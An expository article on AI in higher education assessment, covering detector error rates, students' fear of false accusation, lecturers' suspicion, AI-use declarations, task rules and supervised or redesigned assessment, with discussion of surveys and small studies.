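University panels in the UK normally decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning they must find it more likely than not that the student broke the rules. Many American universities use the same standard, which they call "preponderance of the evidence", while others require "clear and convincing" evidence. In Spain, administrative law presumes a student at a public university innocent until the university proves the offence.

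A detector can easily meet the balance of probabilities if that standard is taken literally. With the invented test, a flag is more likely right than wrong once AI has written more than 2.4% of the essays. At 5%, a panel that accepted flags as proof would punish 19 honest students along with the 40 who had used AI. An impression from reading is much weaker evidence. If a lecturer is as accurate as the admissions officers, their suspicion is more likely right than wrong only when AI has written more than about a third of the essays.

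Universities therefore usually want more than a score. Atamhenwan told Times Higher Education that most institutional guidelines don't treat a score alone as proof. The Autonomous University of Madrid (UAM) takes the same position, and Manchester doesn't accept detector output as evidence at all. The Universitat de València's *Code of Practice for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* lets lecturers use plagiarism and similarity tools to look for misuse of AI, but treats the results as indications to weigh with other evidence. The university must justify its decision and give the student a chance to be heard. Lecturers can ask students to defend their work orally and, if they suspect fraud, to provide drafts, notes, earlier versions or the document's editing history.

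Suppose all 59 students with flagged essays have to explain their work in person. Of the 40 who used AI, 30 fail, and so does one of the 19 who didn't, perhaps from nerves. That means 30 of the 31 who fail, or 97%, used AI. Failing the interview is therefore strong evidence of AI use, whereas the flag alone was doubtful, but ten students who used AI still pass.

A second detector adds much less, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In the study by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, we would have expected all seven to wrongly flag about three essays at most.

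Drafts and editing histories can clear a student, but their absence proves little. Some people write an essay in one sitting, and others lose their notes.

### AI use that nobody catches

Lecturers also err when they fail to notice AI use, and this harms students who keep the rules. Those students compete for marks with classmates who used AI to produce their essays in a few minutes, and the Reading experiment suggests that the AI essays may get higher marks.

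AI use can be common even where a rule forbids it. Applicants to the public policy programme had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, but in 2025, 56% of them submitted at least one essay that GPTZero confidently classified as AI-written. When AI writing is this common, a flag from a good detector is very likely to be right.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training people to use detectors responsibly instead of banning them, and for institutions to agree on how to use them so that lecturers don't have to improvise. There is a good case for this, because a ban doesn't stop lecturers from being suspicious, and a lecturer without a detector may rely on her own reading, which is usually less accurate. Valencia's ban makes more sense if the new oral and handwritten tests replace the essays that lecturers now worry about.

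Jabarian and Imas suggest a way to balance the two errors. An institution decides what false positive rate it can tolerate, then compares how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, a department that receives 950 honest essays should expect no more than about five false flags. It would still have to hear those five students before deciding their cases.

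## What does suspicion do to students and to teaching?

Few students face a misconduct hearing, but nearly three in four fear being wrongly accused of misusing AI, according to Packback's *The AI Trust Gap in Higher Education*. Packback surveyed 691 students in January 2026 and sells teaching software, so it has some interest in the problem. The fear looks excessive compared with the best detectors' error rates on fully human essays, but students don't know which detector their lecturer uses, and even a small chance of suspension is frightening.

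### Turning off software the university provides

Luo (2024), in *How does GenAI affect trust in teacher-student relationships?*, interviewed 11 students at a university in Hong Kong, most of them training to be teachers or planning to work in education. The university had given every student access to ChatGPT and permitted any use that was "ethical and appropriate". All 11 still worried about misconduct. One often used ChatGPT but avoided it for every assignment, and also switched off Grammarly. Another avoided AI because a misconduct hearing would involve the dean and other strangers, so a lecturer's trust wouldn't be enough. A third knew of someone on the same programme who got a high AI score in Turnitin and had to defer their studies for six months.

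A student who would have had ChatGPT write half an essay probably learns more without it. Avoiding AI more clearly harms students who give up grammar correction, or explanations they can't easily get elsewhere. Some of the students interviewed for Route Fifty's *University students feel ‘anxious, confused and distrustful’ about AI in the classroom* (2025) found a chatbot less intimidating than visiting a professor.

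Others use AI but hesitate to declare it. One of Luo's students had a professor who explicitly allowed ChatGPT for brainstorming, grammar, structure and feedback. The student still worried that the professor would think they had used it too much, or would favour classmates who hadn't used it. EHU and Manchester require students to declare AI use, so a student there who keeps quiet out of this fear breaks the rules even if the use itself was permitted.

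Luo's students weren't asking lecturers to stop looking for cheats. One complained that classmates generated whole essays with AI and got a B+ without anyone noticing. Another ran a course outline through an AI detector, concluded that the lecturer had used AI to write it, and called this hypocrisy. Luo observes that the student didn't seem to realise the detector might be wrong.

Luo blames a lack of "two-way transparency". Students must declare their AI use, and one professor asked for their chat records too, but few lecturers explained how a declaration would affect the mark. At this university only lecturers could see Turnitin's AI score, and three students had run their work through other detectors before submitting it. Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, reports that fear of anti-AI bias discourages many faculty from disclosing their own AI use.

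Eleven volunteers can show how fear affects some students, but not how many it affects. A larger Hong Kong study of 58 students and 12 teachers also found anxiety and unclear rules. According to HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* (2025), some of the students had been penalised for work they wrote entirely themselves. None of this research measured wellbeing with a standard questionnaire, so we can't say whether students are more anxious than they have always been before handing in important work.

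### Where do the 62% and 57% come from?

*When it comes to AI, faculty are from Mars* (Kamel, 2026), an opinion article in Times Higher Education, cites a study in which 62% of students felt that their lecturers were automatically suspicious of them. In the same study, 57% hid their AI use even when they believed it was legitimate.

Kamel describes the source only as "a study of teacher‑student relationships" and explains its results as a failure of mutual transparency. This sounds very much like Luo's study, which has "teacher‑student relationships" in its title and two-way transparency as its main theme. But Luo reports no percentages, and a sample of 11 students could not produce these, since six out of 11 is 55% and seven is 64%.

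The figures may come from another study, or Kamel may have attached them to the wrong one. They aren't safe to use until someone identifies the source, its sample and its questions. (The article ends with a note that an AI model reviewed the English. It's tempting to blame AI for the numbers, but there is no evidence for that, and this sort of inference is what makes students reluctant to declare their own use.)

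### How lecturers mark when AI is possible

Alexandra Farazouli and three colleagues at Stockholm University asked 24 lecturers from four departments in the humanities and social sciences to mark take-home exam answers, some by students and some by ChatGPT. The lecturers didn't know which were which. Stockholm University's *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* (2023) reports that the pass rate for ChatGPT's answers ranged from 37.5% in education to 85.7% in philosophy. Lecturers praised the language of these answers but criticised their argument, their references and their relevance to the course.

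The researchers also found "patterns of downgrading" in the marks for the students' answers. Lecturers were more critical of flaws in structure and style, and several suspected that a bot had written students' texts. They tended to mark differently from usual because they knew AI might have written the answers. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT may make lecturers more critical and suspicious of students' work.

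The lecturers may have given lower marks because students' prose seemed worse alongside ChatGPT's smoother prose, rather than because they suspected cheating. Clumsy structure, if anything, suggests that a person wrote the text, so it would be odd for suspicious markers to penalise it. If the comparison did lower the marks, students who write their own essays would still be marked down, and reassuring lecturers about cheating wouldn't prevent that.

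Stockholm University's *PhD defence Alexandra Farazouli* (2026) reports that in group interviews after the marking, the possibility of AI writing led lecturers to question who had written a text, and in some cases reinforced their mistrust of students. Lecturers in a later study for the same thesis called AI disruptive but potentially transformative, and felt they had to rethink what they taught and how they assessed it. At Lund University, Forsyth and Glessmer (2025) found in *How teachers build trust with students in the presence of GenAI* that teachers thought about AI a lot but were often unsure what to do about it.

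Some lecturers have moved from doubt to alarm. In Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?*, a law lecturer describes a marked change in the quality and style of students' work and sees no solution except returning to in-person exams. A lecturer who notices such a change can't tell from it which students used AI, and so may start to doubt them all.

News coverage probably adds to the alarm. The Star's *'Very serious'* (2026) used that phrase in its headline about Chirikov's American study, in which 9% of students had used AI to cheat. Chirikov had himself called the problem "a very serious challenge", but a lecturer who remembers only the headline will probably imagine a much higher figure. Some students in Luo's study had seen online reports of students having to defend themselves at hearings, and one blamed the media, along with early bans, for the idea that using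 AI means making no effort.

Farazouli thinks the underlying problem predates AI. In an interview with Kronholm (2026), *AI makes old problems seem new*, she argued that as universities expanded and resources grew tight, they reduced academic integrity largely to detecting plagiarism and neglected honesty, originality and respect for authors. Lecturers who learned to think of integrity as catching copied text would naturally respond to AI by trying to catch AI-written text too.

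### What do instructors say to students they suspect?

Petricini, Zipf and Wu (2025, *RESEARCH-AI*, Frontiers in Communication) surveyed 85 faculty and 66 students at a large American research university between March and May 2024. They asked faculty how they had approached, or would approach, a student they suspected of using AI to cheat or plagiarise. Sixty-nine faculty answered, and the researchers sorted most of the answers into four groups.

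| Approach | What the instructor does | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Follows the misconduct policy, often by failing or reporting the student | 39% |
| Integrity-focused | Discusses ethical AI use with the student | 25% |
| Collaborative | Tries to solve the problem together with the student | 20% |
| Dismissive | Doesn't pursue the case, or assumes the assignment instructions were enough | 9% |

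The rule-based group of faculty is the largest, with 27 people, but 31 chose one of the two approaches based on conversation. These numbers contradict the paper's claim that faculty "overwhelmingly" rely on punitive approaches. Because the question covered both past and imagined cases, though, some of those 31 may be harsher when faced with a real suspicious essay than their answers suggest.

The gentler approach can still presume guilt. One instructor in the integrity-focused group would talk to the student "to understand why they used AI", which a student who hadn't used it would hear as a polite accusation. Asking how the student wrote the essay wouldn't assume they had used AI, and this may matter more to an honest student than whether the instructor sounds strict or kind.

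Petricini and colleagues measured how much students distrusted the process, but not how students receive these messages, since they didn't show them any. On a scale where 3 was neutral, students averaged 4.25 for worry about being falsely blamed and only 3.34 for confidence that instructors would believe a denial. Instructors tended to think that students misuse AI (3.78) but doubted that detectors are accurate (2.74), so many may have been relying on their own reading, which is usually less accurate than a detector. These averages are rough because they come from 66 volunteers at a university of over 40,000 students.

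Luo's interviews give some idea of how students respond to messages about AI use before anyone is under suspicion. One student said that stressing the penalties for undeclared AI use makes students think AI is inherently bad, so they trust lecturers less when told that declaring it is safe. Another felt more comfortable acknowledging AI use to a professor who had spent 15 minutes of each session trying out ChatGPT with the class and had warned that detectors make mistakes. That professor may have been easier to trust in other ways too, so we can't attribute the student's comfort to the message alone.

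### Not knowing where you stand

Gracie Otley, education officer at the students' union of Manchester Metropolitan University (a separate institution from the University of Manchester), thinks the main thing students lack is confidence. In *Students just need to know where they stand on AI* (Otley, 2026), she accepts that different subjects need different rules but complains that nobody explains the differences. If one module allows AI, the next forbids it, and neither gives a reason, the rules seem arbitrary and students start second-guessing themselves.

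The anxiety Otley hears about most comes just before students submit an assignment. They may have used AI to organise notes or clarify the brief, and are no longer sure whether a lecturer will see the result as their own work or whether it shows what they know. Otley writes that students who used AI legitimately feel this as much as anyone, and that fear of a false accusation discourages them from being open about using it. She wants them to have an official chance to check their work before submitting it, and warns that new kinds of assessment will only move the anxiety elsewhere if nobody explains them.

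Her evidence is mostly conversations with students, but larger surveys support part of it. The University of Gothenburg's *Universities need more dialogue on the role of AI in education* describes a survey answered by 541 students and 128 teachers at a Swedish social sciences faculty, in which many students were uncertain which uses of AI were ethically appropriate. HEPI's *Policy Note 61* (2025) found that UK policies on AI in assessment were generally clear, but that students were unsure what acceptable use looked like. The American students in Petricini's survey also rated their instructors' policies as clear (4.03), but still worried about being falsely blamed.

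In *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning* (2026), Jim Dickinson and Mack Marshall argue that students are making rational choices in a system that has removed the incentives to learn, and disagree that students are confused. In *Trained to stop learning* (2026), they add that assessment design, not AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or to produce work.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Otley herself says that for many students the mark matters most and that people take the most efficient route to it. Incentives may well explain why one student has AI write an essay, while uncertainty may well explain why another is afraid to admit asking it about the brief. Otley's argument is stronger for the second student, whom a suspicious lecturer is also more likely to treat unfairly.

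### Does suspicion cause concealment?

Some of Luo's students said that they were reluctant to declare AI use because they feared how lecturers would react. This is direct testimony, though people can be wrong about their own motives. According to The Hechinger Report, the University of Chicago researchers suspected a different cause, shame in front of other students. Shame would lead students to hide AI use even if every lecturer trusted them.

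There is less direct evidence that concealment makes lecturers more suspicious, but it plausibly could. Suppose that in a class of 100, 60 students use AI in permitted ways and another ten have it write their essays. If all 60 declare their use, only the ten cheats conceal theirs. If fear stops 40 of the 60 from declaring it, 50 students conceal their use. A lecturer who finds out will see five times as much concealment, although no more students are cheating, and she can't tell the 40 frightened students from the ten dishonest ones. If she responds with sterner warnings, even fewer may declare their use next year.

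Suspicion and concealment could therefore make each other worse. They could also rise together because of something else, such as vague rules or a real increase in cheating. A survey that finds more concealment among students who feel suspected can't show which explanation is right, and neither could Kamel's percentages, even if they proved genuine.

An experiment could test the effect of suspicion on declarations. Researchers would randomly assign seminar groups to receive either a stern warning about undeclared AI use or a friendly explanation of what to declare and why, with the same rules and penalties for everyone. They would then compare declarations with logs from AI accounts that the university provides:

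hidden use = logged use − declared use

Suppose 60% of students in both sets of groups use AI, but 45% declare it after the friendly message and only 20% after the warning. Then 15% of students would be hiding their use after the friendly message and 40% after the warning, so the warning would have caused more concealment. Without the logs, researchers couldn't tell whether the warning had made students hide their AI use or put them off using AI. But the logs would miss students who switched to a private account, which frightened students might be more likely to do.

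Testing whether suspicion affects marking would take a separate experiment. Researchers would randomly split lecturers into two groups to mark the same student-written essays, and tell only one group beforehand that AI might have written some of them. A difference in average marks too large to be chance would come from the suspicion, because neither group would have ChatGPT's polished answers for comparison.

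Researchers could test whether suspicion and concealment reinforce each other by following the same lecturers and students for a year or more. They would check whether suspicion in one term predicts a rise in concealment in the next, and vice versa. This would show which came first, though a cheating scandal during the study could still affect both.

The Stockholm study comes closest to these designs because its lecturers marked real texts without knowing who wrote them. But the university's summary doesn't mention a comparison group of lecturers who had no reason to suspect AI. Petricini and colleagues ran a single survey. Luo interviewed students at one point in time and recommends longitudinal research next.

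## What could universities do instead of relying on suspicion?

Universities can set clear rules for each task, ask students to declare their AI use, get students and lecturers to talk about how they use AI, and change assessment so it shows what a student can do. Many have already started. In HEPI's surveys, the share of UK undergraduates who said their assessment had changed in response to AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 65% in 2026, according to the QAA.

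Much of the British evidence on these measures comes from two 2026 projects by Wonkhe, a website about higher education. Dickinson and Marshall surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions, reached through students' unions, and weighted the answers by gender and level of study. They also ran focus groups with student representatives in February and March. They concluded that assessment design matters more than AI policy.

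Wonkhe carried out the other project with Studiosity, which sells study support. Abrahams and McVitty (2026) describe it in *Keeping the learning real in the AI age requires coordination*. The two organisations reviewed universities' policies and the OIA's guidance, and held three online round tables, two with university leaders and one with student representatives. They found universities moving away from detecting misconduct and towards teaching students to use AI well, and concluded that no single measure is enough.

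Abrahams works for Studiosity, which has an interest in that conclusion. The company's entry in HEPI's *Ethical AI in higher education* says it provides writing feedback and "assessment security" to hundreds of universities, so it could profit from both more support for students and more checks on what they have learned. Round tables are also better for finding out what universities are trying than whether it works.

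### Clear rules for each task

With task rules, students know before they start which uses of AI an assignment allows. Some universities divide tasks into open and closed, others use a traffic light or a five-point scale, and Manchester has four categories. These rules deal with the disagreement over acceptable use, but they don't show lecturers how much AI their students use.

Dickinson and Marshall want more detailed rules for each stage of the work: interpreting the brief, research, structuring, drafting and checking. For a history essay, students might be allowed to use AI to find sources and correct spelling, but have to plan the argument and write the draft themselves. One student in the survey had AI reorganise part of an argument and couldn't tell whether that counted as acceptable editing, but would have known under a rule like this.

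Lecturers on the same course also need to agree on what AI use they allow. A staff member told the QAA that students could get into trouble on one module for something that was fine on another at the same level of the same programme. The QAA concluded that students may have to satisfy both the rules and the person marking their work. In one of Dickinson and Marshall's focus groups, a student said she had emailed her department to ask what an assignment permitted. The department sent her to the academic integrity lead, who also ran the module. He told her to ask the academic integrity lead, which was his own role. She gave up, avoided AI and stayed up all night to finish.

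Clearer policies haven't obviously changed what students do. In HEPI's surveys, the share of students who thought their university had a clear policy on AI in assessed work rose from 63% in 2024 to 81% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who had ever put AI-generated text directly into assessed work quadrupled, though it might have risen more without the policies.

Unnecessarily strict rules would also probably hold back poorer students more than richer ones. Wonkhe (2026) reports that 85% of students from lower-occupation backgrounds consider the assignment guidelines when deciding how to use AI, compared with 61% of those from professional and managerial backgrounds. The main weakness of any rule for unsupervised work is that it disadvantages the students who take it seriously, and the lecturer can't see who ignored it.

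### Declarations of AI use

Asking students to declare how they used AI could help with the factual disagreement about what they use it for. A lecturer who reads forty forms saying "AI explained the two hardest articles to me" learns about a use of AI that the essays wouldn't have shown. According to the QAA, declarations are now close to routine in UK universities that have engaged with AI.

Declarations depend on honesty, though, and students may have good reasons not to be honest. A languages student in Dickinson and Marshall's research avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect the mark. A business postgraduate had one tutor who encouraged using AI as a guide and another who forbade it, and then had to sign a statement that they hadn't used it, although they had. With a form like that, students who may have done nothing wrong end up making false statements.

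Dickinson and Marshall want universities to replace declarations with better guidance. Their headline finding is that declarations penalise honest students "while catching none of the heavy users". In the detailed findings, they write only that heavy users are "presumably" the least likely to declare honestly. This is plausible, but conversations with student representatives can't establish it. That would require comparing declarations with records of what students did.

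A better form might fix part of the problem. It could ask only about uses the assignment permits. The university could also hide it from the marker until the mark is final, as many universities do with students' names. A student who had AI explain an article would then have less to fear from saying so. Hiding the form wouldn't work when the essay contains AI-generated text, because the marker needs to know which sentences the student wrote.

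Christian Rojas compared declared AI use with no AI use in two back-to-back sections of the same economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. One section of 29 students was encouraged to use AI, according to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*. Rojas writes in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that these students received training and had to disclose their use, while the other section was not allowed AI and learned other study strategies. The AI section reported greater efficiency and confidence but did no better on supervised exams.

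The experiment shows that a lecturer can openly allow AI, with disclosure, without an obvious fall in exam results. But Rojas introduced permission, training and disclosure together, so we can't tell what disclosure contributed. Exam scores also can't show whether students' disclosures were true.

### Open discussion between students and lecturers

A seminar group could spend half an hour before the first assignment comparing how its members and the lecturer use AI. The lecturer might learn that most students want help with difficult reading, and the students might learn why she objects to AI outlines. Of the four measures, only this one could both clarify how people use AI and address the disagreement over what is acceptable.

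Students seem to have plenty to contribute to AI policies. Dickinson and Marshall found that many had worked out their own principles, such as asking AI to structure ideas but never to supply them. They had mostly done this alone. One engineering student hadn't heard others talk about using AI, because it might look like cheating or a failure to understand the assignment. Some universities are writing their AI policies with students, which both staff and students welcomed in the QAA's discussions. It isn't yet clear whether students are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

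Few students will admit in front of the lecturer who marks their work that AI wrote half of their last essay, and the ones who speak up may be those with nothing to hide. An anonymous poll would help. The lecturer could write down her own guess before seeing the results. If she guesses that 20 of her 30 students have had AI draft part of an essay and nine say they have, the class can discuss the gap.

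Students may under-report their AI use even in an anonymous poll, and the list experiment is too imprecise for a single class. With 15 students in each group and the same spread of answers as in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 37 percentage points. A department could run the experiment across all its students and share the result with lecturers, but they would learn little from it about their own classes.

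Publishing the results could also push more students to use AI. Some students told the QAA that they felt they had to use it to keep up with their peers. If a lecturer announces that 80% of the class uses AI, a student who had avoided it may decide that she has to use it too. Reporting particular uses would be safer, since telling students that most of them ask AI to explain the reading puts less pressure on them to have it write an essay.

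Lecturers also need to know enough about AI to lead the discussion. In interviews described in Times Higher Education's *Students ‘confused about assessment purpose’ in age of AI* (2026), early-career academics at UK universities said they felt unsupported in working with students who use AI. Training exists, but one staff member told the QAA that only "the keen beans" come, so the lecturers most suspicious of their students may well be the least likely to attend.

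### Redesigned and supervised assessment

With supervised assessment, lecturers don't need to work out what a student did at home. They can see directly what the student can do without help, which is one part of the disagreement about learning.

Dickinson and Marshall's case for assessment design starts with two students in the same focus group. A maths student used AI carefully because she had an exam coming on similar material. A computing student whose module had no exam worked on "autopilot", let AI structure her whole assignment, and didn't do well. Dickinson and Marshall attribute the difference to the exam, but the students also differed in other ways, including their subject.

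A biomedical science student gave better evidence by comparing their own behaviour in two situations. When there is an exam ahead, the student has AI explain the material, argues with it and asks it for quizzes, but when there is only coursework, the student just wants to get it finished. This is one person's account, but it makes it easy to believe that the type of assessment affects how students use AI.

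In the survey, students who thought their course mainly rewarded outputs used AI at about twice the rate of those who felt it valued thinking. Bad assessments may drive students to AI. Or students who let AI do an assignment may learn little from it and then conclude that the assignment was pointless. A survey at one point in time can't show which explanation is right. It also measured students' opinions of their assessments, which may depend on how much they like the course.

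Supporting the claim that assessment matters more than policy requires comparing the two. Dickinson and Marshall's evidence on policy comes largely from focus groups, where students described contradictory rules and badly designed forms. That shows that poor policies don't work well, but not how good policies would compare with better assessments.

Their practical recommendation is still sensible. They want lecturers to hold short conversations with students about some of their assessed work, as a normal part of the course rather than a misconduct investigation. Speaking to 200 students for five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours per assignment, but picking a quarter of them at random each time would reduce that to just over four hours. A student with eight assignments in a year would have only a 10% chance of never being picked (0.75⁸), so nearly everyone would have a reason to understand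 what they submit. Because selection would be random, being invited wouldn't imply that a student was suspected of misconduct.

Some students would find even this hard. One mature student said that an interview-style assessment had distressed many of her classmates, and that she expressed herself better on paper than in speech. Dickinson and Marshall recommend ungraded practice and alternative formats for students who need them. Students in the focus groups wanted conversations but dreaded presentations.

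The case for supervision is stronger where take-home work decides most of the grade. Gizmodo reports that Chirikov analysed more than 500,000 course enrolments in 84 departments at a large Texas university from 2018 to 2025. Grades rose mostly in courses with a lot of writing and coding, where take-home assignments counted most. Permitted AI help could also raise grades, so the pattern doesn't show how much students cheated. The increases are a problem for employers who rely on those grades, whether or not the students cheated.

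A supervised three-hour exam can't show whether a student can spend ten weeks finding sources, abandoning a bad idea and rewriting a draft. Students value essays for a similar reason. In Dickinson and Marshall's survey, 91% had written essays, and about the same share were confident that essays showed what they had learned. Abrahams and McVitty add that closed assessments are hard to run at scale, make inclusion more difficult and are themselves "increasingly vulnerable".

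Lecturers can instead mark the process, for example by collecting notes and drafts along with the essay. This keeps the long project but takes much longer to mark. Some students told the QAA that it felt like a check on whether they had cheated. A university that introduced it to reduce suspicion could end up monitoring students more.

### Honest students may still learn less

The best argument against relying on trust alone is that students might be learning less than their marks suggest even if they all followed the rules and declared every use of AI truthfully.

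Canal UGR's *Un estudio de la UGR constata que la IA mejora el rendimiento* (2026) reports on a small study of an AI tutor by José Andrés González and colleagues at the University of Granada, with 52 students training to teach young children. The students did notably better on the tasks they completed with the tutor, but the improvement didn't carry over to the final exam.

The headline of Nova Ciencia's *La inteligencia artificial mejora en rendimiento académico inmediato* (2026) adds that AI "penalises" students in the long run. That goes too far, because losing a benefit is different from being harmed. With only 52 students, the study could also have missed a real effect on the exam. Even with two equal groups, it would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is large.

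A larger study found much the same. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a university course on mathematical proof with about 150 students in two groups, one of which got an AI tutor first. That group then averaged 99.6% on its homework, compared with 96.6% for the other. The difference disappeared once both groups had the tutor, so the tutor probably caused it. However, the groups' midterm scores didn't differ significantly, and the homework marks were too close to 100% to show much learning.

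AI didn't detectably lower exam results in these two studies or in Rojas's experiment. However, all three tested AI tutors or AI use with training, and many students use AI differently. *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 American college students by researchers at the University of Southern California. Most used AI for "executive help", meaning quick solutions with minimal effort, and fewer used it for "instrumental help", such as clarifying a concept or building a skill.

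Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it to learn. The university's summary says that most students take shortcuts unless professors guide them. The survey can't quite show that guidance causes the difference, because keen students may choose such professors or be more likely to remember their advice.

At a selective university in Chile, encouraging students to use the university's chatbot before a midterm increased their reported use but didn't improve their results. Guidance on using it to learn, given before the final exam, raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. Simply telling students they may use AI probably does much less for their learning than showing them how to study with it.

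AI can also teach well over short periods. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring among 2,383 participants preparing for questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Learning gains from an hour with an AI tutor were statistically equivalent to those from an hour with a human tutor, meaning any difference was reliably smaller than a set margin. But results from an hour of tutoring can't show what students will remember at the end of a semester.

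The most worrying figures seem to come from schools. The Decoder reports on a study of 26,000 students in which those who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it five hours or more lost 30%. The estimated penalty fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. University students may be better at deciding when to use AI, though the USC survey gives little reason to think so.

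AI doesn't inevitably weaken learning, but marks for work done with AI are a poor guide to what a student has learned. Even a university that trusts its students therefore needs some assessment without AI.

### Which measures would narrow the perception gap?

Open discussion, combined with anonymous polls, is the most promising way to narrow the gap, because it gives lecturers information about the students they teach. Universities could test this cheaply by giving a random half of their lecturers the results of an anonymous student survey in October, then asking all lecturers in spring to estimate AI use among their current students. If the informed half gave more accurate estimates, that would show the information had helped. The researchers would also have to ask whether those lecturers had become less suspicious, since a lecturer can accept a lower figure and still distrust individual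 students.

Declarations could make the gap between lecturers' estimates and students' actual AI use look smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of a class declare that AI drafted part of an essay, and the same 40% admit it in a survey. A lecturer who believes the declarations will guess 40%, so the measured gap will be zero. If the true figure is 60%, she is underestimating by 20 points.

Clear rules wouldn't narrow the gap directly, and could widen it. If half the students who let AI draft their essays stopped because of a new rule, and their lecturers didn't notice, the rule would have done some good, but the lecturers would overestimate AI use by more than before.

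Supervised assessment mainly makes the gap matter less. A student who gains 20 marks on an essay by having AI write it gains 20 marks on the module if the essay counts for the whole mark, but only eight if it counts for 40%. The lecturer then has less reason to worry about who wrote the essay, and a wrong guess does less damage.

Supervision could also create a new source of suspicion. A lecturer who sees a student get 75 for an essay and 55 in the exam may take the difference as proof of cheating. But the Granada students did better with their AI tutor than their exam results would suggest, and they were using a tool they had been given for the study.
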